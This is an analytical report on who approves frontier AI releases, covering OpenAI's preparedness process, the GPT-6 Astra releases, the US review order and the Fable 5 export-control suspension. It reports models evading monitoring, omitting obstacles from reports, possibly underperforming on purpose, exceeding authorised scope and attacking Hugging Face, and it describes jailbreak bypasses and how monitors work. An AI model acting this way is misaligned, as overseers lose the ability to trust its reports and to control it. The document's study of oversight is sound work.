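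A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the release could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

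The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the Advisory Group, so the group cannot block a launch by delaying its advice. The board can reverse leadership's decision or order a different course, which could include a delay.

| Person or group | Role | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews both reports and makes a recommendation | Can ask for more tests but cannot refuse |
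| Chief executive or designee | Makes the final decision | Can approve or refuse |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees the process | Can review decisions and demand reports |
| Board of directors | Oversees leadership | Can reverse a decision |
| Outside evaluators | Test models or safeguards when OpenAI asks them to | Can only advise |

At OpenAI, the chief executive must approve a launch. The Advisory Group's review is advisory, and the board has something close to a veto. No rule requires a launch to wait for the board, so the directors can stop one only if they learn of a problem in time.

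The chief executive, who approves releases, is also responsible for the company's growth and so is not independent of the business. Leadership appoints the Advisory Group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms. OpenAI says this keeps perspectives fresh, but a member who opposed a profitable launch might worry about reappointment. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed, so a single recommendation could hide a serious disagreement, as Thiokol's signed recommendation did before the Challenger launch.

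The approver also depends on the staff who assess the risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. If OpenAI did move these specialists into teams that build products, the Advisory Group would have lost one of its few sources of evidence from outside those teams.

### Additions since 2025

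OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the 2025 rules do, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI must also record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that justification. This requirement is useful because it helps staff see when an old approval needs review.

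The new framework does not change who approves a release. It refers readers to the 2025 rules, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach when it published the framework on 28 May. For Europe, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee these risks.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest one published.

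OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a process that covers research, internal use and external release. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and a board committee oversees the process. The resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the Advisory Group, so some decisions could bypass the group. That could be sensible for minor updates, but it would give much of the authority to whoever decides which updates are minor.

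### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions, and said government agencies and safety organisations would test it.

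On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for both conclusions. On a public test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On that test, Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page.

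The evidence for the safeguards was less conclusive. In tests that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts. To judge the remaining risk, an approver would need to know how often all these layers fail together.

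OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the wrong target. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Even no attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, by the rule of thumb for rare events. Astra may also have recognised that it was in a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers GPT-6 Astra highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without showing that awareness in its visible reasoning.

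OpenAI was still carrying out a new round of attempts to break the safeguards when it announced that they were adequate, and it began releasing the model two days later. The new tests may have finished by then. If they revealed a problem later, OpenAI could limit the damage because it kept the model on its own computers. It also gave the most advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. Anthropic had already limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026.

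Neither of OpenAI's two announcements about Astra names the person who approved the release. Under the 2025 rules, it should have been the chief executive or a designee. They also omit what the Advisory Group recommended, whether anyone objected, and whether the board reviewed the decision. OpenAI published much more about the model itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and has 70 pages of material before its assessment under the preparedness rules.

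### Setting the standard during the review

OpenAI's 2025 rules did not yet specify adequate safeguards and security controls for a model with Critical cyber capabilities. They required the company to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them. OpenAI had no such model at the time and expected to update the rules before it had one. It was still rewriting them when Astra reached the Critical threshold.

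Whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt is debatable. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run for later versions on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could say that it had specified the necessary controls by then. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI set out the requirements for releasing a Critical model in the same announcement in which it said that Astra qualified.

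Henry and Ottaviani's model, described earlier, supports setting the standard of evidence before testing begins. Otherwise a company under pressure to launch can choose a standard that its AI model already meets. OpenAI can reasonably object that a standard written in April 2025 might have been too weak or impossible to meet, because nobody knew then what attacks a Critical model would make possible or which defences would work. But OpenAI could have published its standard on 7 August, when it first suspected that Astra was Critical, and reported the results against it in September.

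The 2025 rules also let OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

This clause has a sensible rationale, because withholding a capability achieves less once attackers can get it elsewhere. But it also partly recreates the unilateralist's curse. If every developer had the same clause and kept its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company, one careless release could lower the standard across the industry almost to its own level. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

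### One model shelved and the next released

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

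The GPT-6.1 decision is the clearest evidence that OpenAI can refuse a release, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch to make it. However, a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, since customers do not want an agent that enters systems it should leave alone. OpenAI had also just dealt with the Hugging Face attack, and another incident would have been very damaging. A harder case would be a model that obeyed its customers perfectly but helped some of them attack other people. Refusing to release that model would protect outsiders but hurt the company, and the GPT-6.1 decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would do it.

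Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also its first publicly released model to reach High for AI self-improvement. In extracts quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests.

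These results make it important to know what the approval standard was, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet it and GPT-6.2 Astra passed. They do not mean that the approval was wrongful. If the company had published the required scores and both models' results, outsiders could see whether the second model was safer or the standard had changed.

Outside testing led to a change in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation received access on 26 October and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. It had tested an early version with the separate biological filters switched off, and the model rarely refused requests to help evade screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

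The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the early model would probably not have helped ordinary users evade screening. But the fix restored a second layer of protection in case the filters failed. Although SecureBio could only advise, it improved the release. It had less than three weeks for the whole assessment, which limits what it could have found.

Other evaluators disagreed about how capable the new model was. According to thezvi, Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio's results were mixed and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. In cybersecurity, Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, whereas AISI placed the new model at the frontier. thezvi suspects that the model sometimes did worse on purpose because it recognised the tests. The evaluators also used different tests, which could explain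 much of the disagreement. An approver who received only an average score would not know that the evaluators had disagreed, and so would not know to investigate why.

Later results from AISI suggest that the model was very capable. AISI researchers had spent five months building a simulated company network that they expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AISI tested the models without the guardrails of the public versions.

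With capabilities this strong, the safety of a release depends almost entirely on the safeguards and on who gets access. OpenAI's cyber thresholds no longer help with that decision, because Critical is the highest level. A model could be far more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra without triggering a stricter rule or requiring more senior approval. OpenAI therefore relied on judgement when it tightened access for GPT-6.2 Astra and planned to offer the version that refuses fewer cyber requests only to a small group with separate approval.

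### Did the gate change the decisions?

OpenAI's reviews and tests affected what it released in 2026. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, restricted its strongest cyber capabilities, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and repaired a weakness that SecureBio had found. Several of these steps took time or reduced its revenue, and the company would have had little reason to take them if its reviews were only a formality.

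OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results and earns money from the releases it approves. It also chooses which decisions to explain. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against the company that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI puts growth before safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported these claims, which no court has tested yet.

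The two views are compatible, because a company can take safety findings seriously and still judge borderline cases in its own favour. The effect of the approval step is also hard to separate from the effect of the testing. If engineers had found the same problems and fixed them without being asked, Astra might have launched on the same date with the same limits. The approval step would then have added little, although the engineers might have looked for problems because they knew Astra would need approval.

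OpenAI documents the Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of its recommendations. If the company published how often leadership had rejected the group's advice, and whether leadership had been more or less cautious than the group, outsiders could see whether the advice influenced decisions. Even one published case of leadership going ahead with a launch the group had advised against would be more informative than another long report on test scores.

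### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations will mainly examine training, monitoring and internal use, and have no power to stop a release.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access was narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI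 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Assessors' access to staff matters because written files often omit disagreements, as they did before the Challenger launch. Thiokol's engineers might have been less willing to tell an assessor about the O-rings if their managers had to hear about the conversation first.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's description of its agreement with OpenAI, under which a team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say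 so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, since readers would notice a refusal.

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A chief executive could use the findings when deciding on a release, but only if they arrive before the decision. Several models could launch before a four-month study ends, since OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about 11 weeks.

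### Harm before release

The Hugging Face attack showed that approval required only before launch comes too late for some risks. OpenAI's 2025 rules also cover important agents that it uses only internally, but they focus on deployment, and much of the danger can arise earlier, in training and testing.

OpenAI has begun to hold its reviews earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, often while using software tools. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal it was working towards.

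A training gate is harder to operate than a release gate because the approver has no finished model to test and must rely on forecasts and the security of the training environment. The company can partly make up for this by dividing a long run into stages and testing the model at each one. It also needs to detect trouble quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI designed its new monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. An agent could still do considerable damage in that time, so monitoring works best when the agent cannot reach the outside world.

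Stopping a training run is easier than recalling a released model because the company controls the computers and no customers depend on the model. The company mainly loses time, so extra caution does relatively little harm during training, although a long pause can leave the company behind if competitors continue.

### AI systems as reviewers

OpenAI already uses AI to make small approval decisions. In its monitoring system, classifier models sort activity into acceptable and suspicious, and automated investigators examine the suspicious cases. When Astra works as an agent, an automatic reviewer can deny permission for an action, and other monitors can stop the work entirely. People could not check so many actions quickly enough.

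Release decisions are far less frequent, but similar pressures apply. OpenAI introduced more automated tests in 2025 partly because it was releasing models more often. An AI system could read every page of an evidence file and compare it with past cases, which a busy executive may never do. For small changes to a filter, an AI reviewer might catch more mistakes than a committee with two minutes per case.

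Under OpenAI's current rules, the approver must be the chief executive or "a person designated by them", so an AI system cannot have formal authority over a release. But AI systems would still largely determine the decision if one ran the tests, another wrote the summary, and the executive had time to read only the summary.

OpenAI warns in the GPT-6.2 system card that a model could alter test results or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and that human reviewers might not catch the changes. GPT-6.2 Astra's observed tendency to omit known obstacles is a milder version of the same problem. If it helped write the evidence file for a release, it could leave out the obstacle that would be the reason to refuse.

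Using a second AI system to check the first may not help much if the same company trained both on similar data, because they could miss the same problems. A company that uses AI in its reviews should therefore record which parts of the review file an AI system produced. Before a major release, people should also repeat at least one decisive test with tools that neither the new model nor any closely related model helped to build.

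## Government review of AI models before release

OpenAI's chief executive approves releases that earn the company money, but outsiders would suffer most of the harm if criminals misused the models. A government reviewer would not depend on that revenue and would have more reason to consider that harm. In June 2026, the US government twice limited who could use a new AI model, weeks after President Trump signed an order meant to keep government reviews of new models voluntary.

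### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a review of "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold that the order does not specify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence, decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify.

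Developers who take part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Under the order's wording, the period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which could be weeks before the public launch, though people often describe it as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

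The order has no procedure for refusing a release, and its section on AI models does not authorise a mandatory licence. As written, it therefore creates an advisory review. Officials can test a model and object to its release, but the developer decides whether to release it.

The clause about licences, however, only stops agencies from basing a licence requirement on that section. Another clause preserves any powers they have under other laws, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore still restrict a model through export controls, and did so ten days later.

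The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review could help agencies find dangers earlier, but could miss models whose developers decline to take part. The review might also be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that hold sensitive details of many models also become a more attractive target for spies.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and arranged to discuss it with industry, according to WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still not public, so it was unclear which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its public guardrails, so OpenAI can apparently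 still share models with at least one ally.

Much of what else is known about the framework comes from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a second-hand account of what three people told Axios, reports that the framework covers closed models but exempts open-source ones. If so, it exempts models with published weights, for which prior review matters most. Even if open models are less capable than the best closed ones, that wouldn't justify a separate exemption, because a capability threshold would already exempt the weaker ones.

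### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Claude Mythos Preview is a separate, earlier model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, and the government's action in June did not affect it.

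According to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the US government several times before the launch of Fable 5 and that the government had not objected. The government had also helped to test the model's safeguards. Governments, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total on this testing, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

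On the evening of 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon showed officials a report of its researchers getting past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company received a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, but was given no details of the threat.

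Anthropic received the formal directive at 5.21 pm. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Lutnick partly reversed the directive on 26 June by letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 remained restricted.

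He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) show that the export controls lasted 18 days and that the public was without Fable 5 for 19, which is why reports differ on the length of the episode.

### Was the directive justified?

The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's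 request, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

The government said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In the directive, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Nolan also relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the bypass. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White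 House never raised the matter with it.

On the public evidence, the directive looks like a wrongful refusal. If attackers could get the same help from other models, withdrawing Fable 5 took little from them and much more from defenders. Officials may have had secret evidence that would change this judgement. They may also have feared that one bypass was a sign of others. That could justify a pause of a few days while experts checked, but 18 days is harder to justify.

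The suspension led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, federal testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong. If so, the improvement was probably small.

The case also shows the limits of testing before release. Amazon reported a bypass within two days of launch, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing. A larger group of users will often find something that testers missed, so a government that reviews models before release also needs a way to respond afterwards and a standard for deciding which discoveries justify withdrawing a model.

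Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. But a developer scoring its own model benefits from low scores, so someone else should repeat the tests.

### An unusual use of export law

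Lutnick's directive relied on a law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes three ways the directive was new. The department appeared to treat a model itself, and not just its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote software in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It also applied a rule about particular countries to foreign nationals everywhere.

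A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls quickly, the courts may never need to decide whether they were lawful.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the directive. They normally review licence applications, but he said this kind of letter did not require their review. He also said that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that a different part of the Commerce Department assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore restrict a model available to hundreds of millions of people after less consultation than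 it would need to license a single export.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The government put pressure on OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a limited release and would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information. The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science offices. Even after OpenAI had told senior officials its plans, Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to proceed until more agencies agreed.

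OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. Twenty partners got access through Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was complying because this seemed the quickest route to a wider release, but that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI had rated the model below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on two browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit by itself.

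The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began.

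The official was right that no law required OpenAI to get permission, but in practice the review was an approval gate, because OpenAI did not launch the model publicly until officials were satisfied. There was no named approver or public decision, so nobody was clearly responsible for wrongly approving or delaying the release. Axios describes tests and meetings but does not report any resulting change to the model, so it is unclear whether the review improved the release or only delayed it.

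Even less is public about the federal review of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said on 7 August that government agencies would test the model, and began releasing it 27 days later. That interval would fit within the order's 30 days, and the administration had just finished its framework. But the dates alone do not show whether officials used the framework, what they found or whether they asked for the limits OpenAI placed on Astra's cyber capabilities. Outsiders may not find out, because the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

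### What a government reviewer can add

A government's intelligence agencies can learn things that a developer cannot. For example, they may discover that a foreign group is already misusing a model, or that a power company's systems have a flaw the model would easily find. Without this information, an internal approver could wrongly approve a release even after doing everything right. But the information helps a developer little unless the government shares it. Anthropic could not have fixed a problem specific to Chinese hackers if nobody had told it about them.

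A single national reviewer could also reduce the unilateralist's curse by holding every developer to the same standard. However, it could do this only for developers under its jurisdiction, and a reported exemption for open models would limit its effect further.

The simplest argument for government review is that governments don't depend on revenue from the models, but they have interests of their own. Three days after signing the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government is therefore a customer of the companies it reviews. The NSA, whose director decides which models qualify, may also want to use the vulnerabilities that a model finds, although fixing them would usually make the public safer. A review body that includes several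 agencies could balance these interests, provided that the agencies responsible for defence have real influence over its decisions.

### The objections

Critics object that developers cannot prepare for a standard they have not seen. An unnamed administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government, but such a remark is not a usable threshold. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn what worries officials. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long set public limits, such as on encryption strength, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of AI capability that trigger review and keep the tests secret.

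Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that only large companies have read the framework and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A coalition from the left and right has asked the government to publish the framework. A small company that cannot find out the rules may delay a harmless model, or release a dangerous one without knowing that officials wanted to see it.

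Unpublished criteria also make political favouritism hard to rule out. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some people suspected that the June directive was further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Nolan reports that Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute.

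The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are some evidence for Sacks, because they show that the government did not single out Anthropic. But it negotiated with OpenAI before a launch, whereas it gave Anthropic a few hours to withdraw a model that was already public. Amodei's refusal to withdraw it or hostility towards his company could explain the difference. If officials had published their criteria and reasons, outsiders could compare the two cases.

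Delay harms defenders most directly, as security leaders argued when they protested against the June directive. Suppose that review delays each of 50 releases by 30 days and prevents one wrongful approval. The other 49 releases are delayed by a total of 1,470 days, or about four years, so review is worthwhile only if that one mistake would have done more harm than the combined delay does to defenders. A model that gave criminals lasting help in attacking hospitals could easily do that much harm, but many models could not. Officials can also shorten the delay by testing while the developer is still running its own tests.

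Delay can be worse for people outside the country that imposes it, who have no vote there. Nolan cites a British MP who said that UK hospitals and researchers had been using Fable 5 before it went offline, and two French politicians who warned that a country relying on technology controlled by others can be cut off from it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, worried that AI companies would react by telling the government less about their models. Anthropic had notified officials repeatedly and still lost its product three days after launch, so other companies might reasonably question whether cooperating would benefit them.

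The last objection is that the government is using pressure instead of law. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary route. De Mooy argues that the order itself cannot compel companies to hand over models, and that they cooperate because they would lose more by resisting. A source told Axios that the result is a "de-facto licensing regime". Officials could reply that Congress moves slowly and informal agreements can keep up with the technology. But that speed is less valuable if companies cannot predict or appeal the decisions.

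Even Anthropic said, in its statement on the day of the directive, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in statute. De Mooy would add a written explanation, a right of appeal and a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. The time limit would protect developers from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency could miss it and let through a model whose weights nobody could take back.

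### Other legal approaches

Most existing laws on advanced AI leave the release decision to the developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. Neither law requires a state official to approve a model. They can expose a developer that ignores its own procedure, but they do less to address weak procedures.

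The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing EU officials to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and, if they find a serious risk, require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers do not need permission to launch, so this review happens mainly after release. It suits models that companies keep on their own computers, but an order to withdraw published weights would come too late.

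The EU law presumes that a model belongs in its most demanding class if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Unlike the NSA's classified tests, this threshold lets developers tell in advance whether the rules are likely to apply. But De Mooy notes that better methods let developers build the same capability with less computation, and that further training can make a model more dangerous without taking it over the limit. The amount of computation is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to test, but not to decide which are safe to release.

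The voluntary accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers their internal controls and outside auditing. A company could still release a model after an auditor told its board that its approval process was failing. Congress could require models to pass a federal review before release, with published criteria and a right of appeal, and the Congressional Research Service lists mandatory pre-release testing among the options. Until Congress does so, an American developer that disagrees with federal reviewers can legally release its model, but risks receiving a letter like the one Anthropic got on 12 June.

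## Consent to prosecution compared with consent to release

Critics of the US government's reviews of AI models want a statute that sets out a clear and fair process. England and Wales have had statutory approval requirements in criminal law since the nineteenth century. For certain offences, nobody can begin a prosecution until a particular law officer or prosecutor consents. Lawyers have long argued about which offences should require consent, and judges have had to decide what happens when a prosecutor fails to get it.

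### Who consents and what they consider

Consent usually comes from the Director of Public Prosecutions or the Attorney General, depending on the offence. The Director heads the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales. The Attorney General is a minister who serves as the government's chief legal adviser and supervises the Director. The Solicitor General, also a minister, can exercise all of the Attorney General's powers, and the two ministers are called the Law Officers.

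Most crimes can be prosecuted without consent. Many of those that need the Attorney General's consent involve national security, foreign relations or free speech. Those listed in the CPS's *Consents to Prosecute* include spying, hostage-taking, developing biological weapons and stirring up racial hatred. Other offences, such as bribery and helping someone to commit suicide, need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, as do most terrorism charges. If a terrorism offence seems to have happened abroad, or to be connected with another country's affairs, the Director must first get the Attorney General's permission.

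Whoever decides on consent applies the same two tests that CPS prosecutors apply to every case. Under the evidential test, a court that applied the law correctly must be more likely than not to convict. A case that fails this test goes no further, however serious the allegation. Under the public-interest test, the prosecutor weighs the reasons for and against a trial, such as the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's health and any risk to national security.

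### One application

Suppose the police arrest a man for publishing leaflets that stir up racial hatred. After they interview him, a CPS prosecutor applies the evidential and public interest tests. If the case fails either one, the prosecutor drops it and the Attorney General never sees it. Requiring the Attorney General's consent therefore cannot correct a prosecutor's mistake in dropping a case, and any approval requirement has the same limit when a proposal is wrongly abandoned before it reaches the approver.

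If the case passes, the prosecutor summarises it on a standard form and a senior colleague checks the application. The Attorney General normally receives this summary and a few key documents, not the whole file. *Consent of the Attorney General to prosecute* (Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes the next steps. Officials read the application and ask for anything missing. One of the Law Officers then applies both tests again to every proposed charge against every proposed defendant. If the Attorney General has a conflict of interest, the Solicitor General can take the case, and vice versa.

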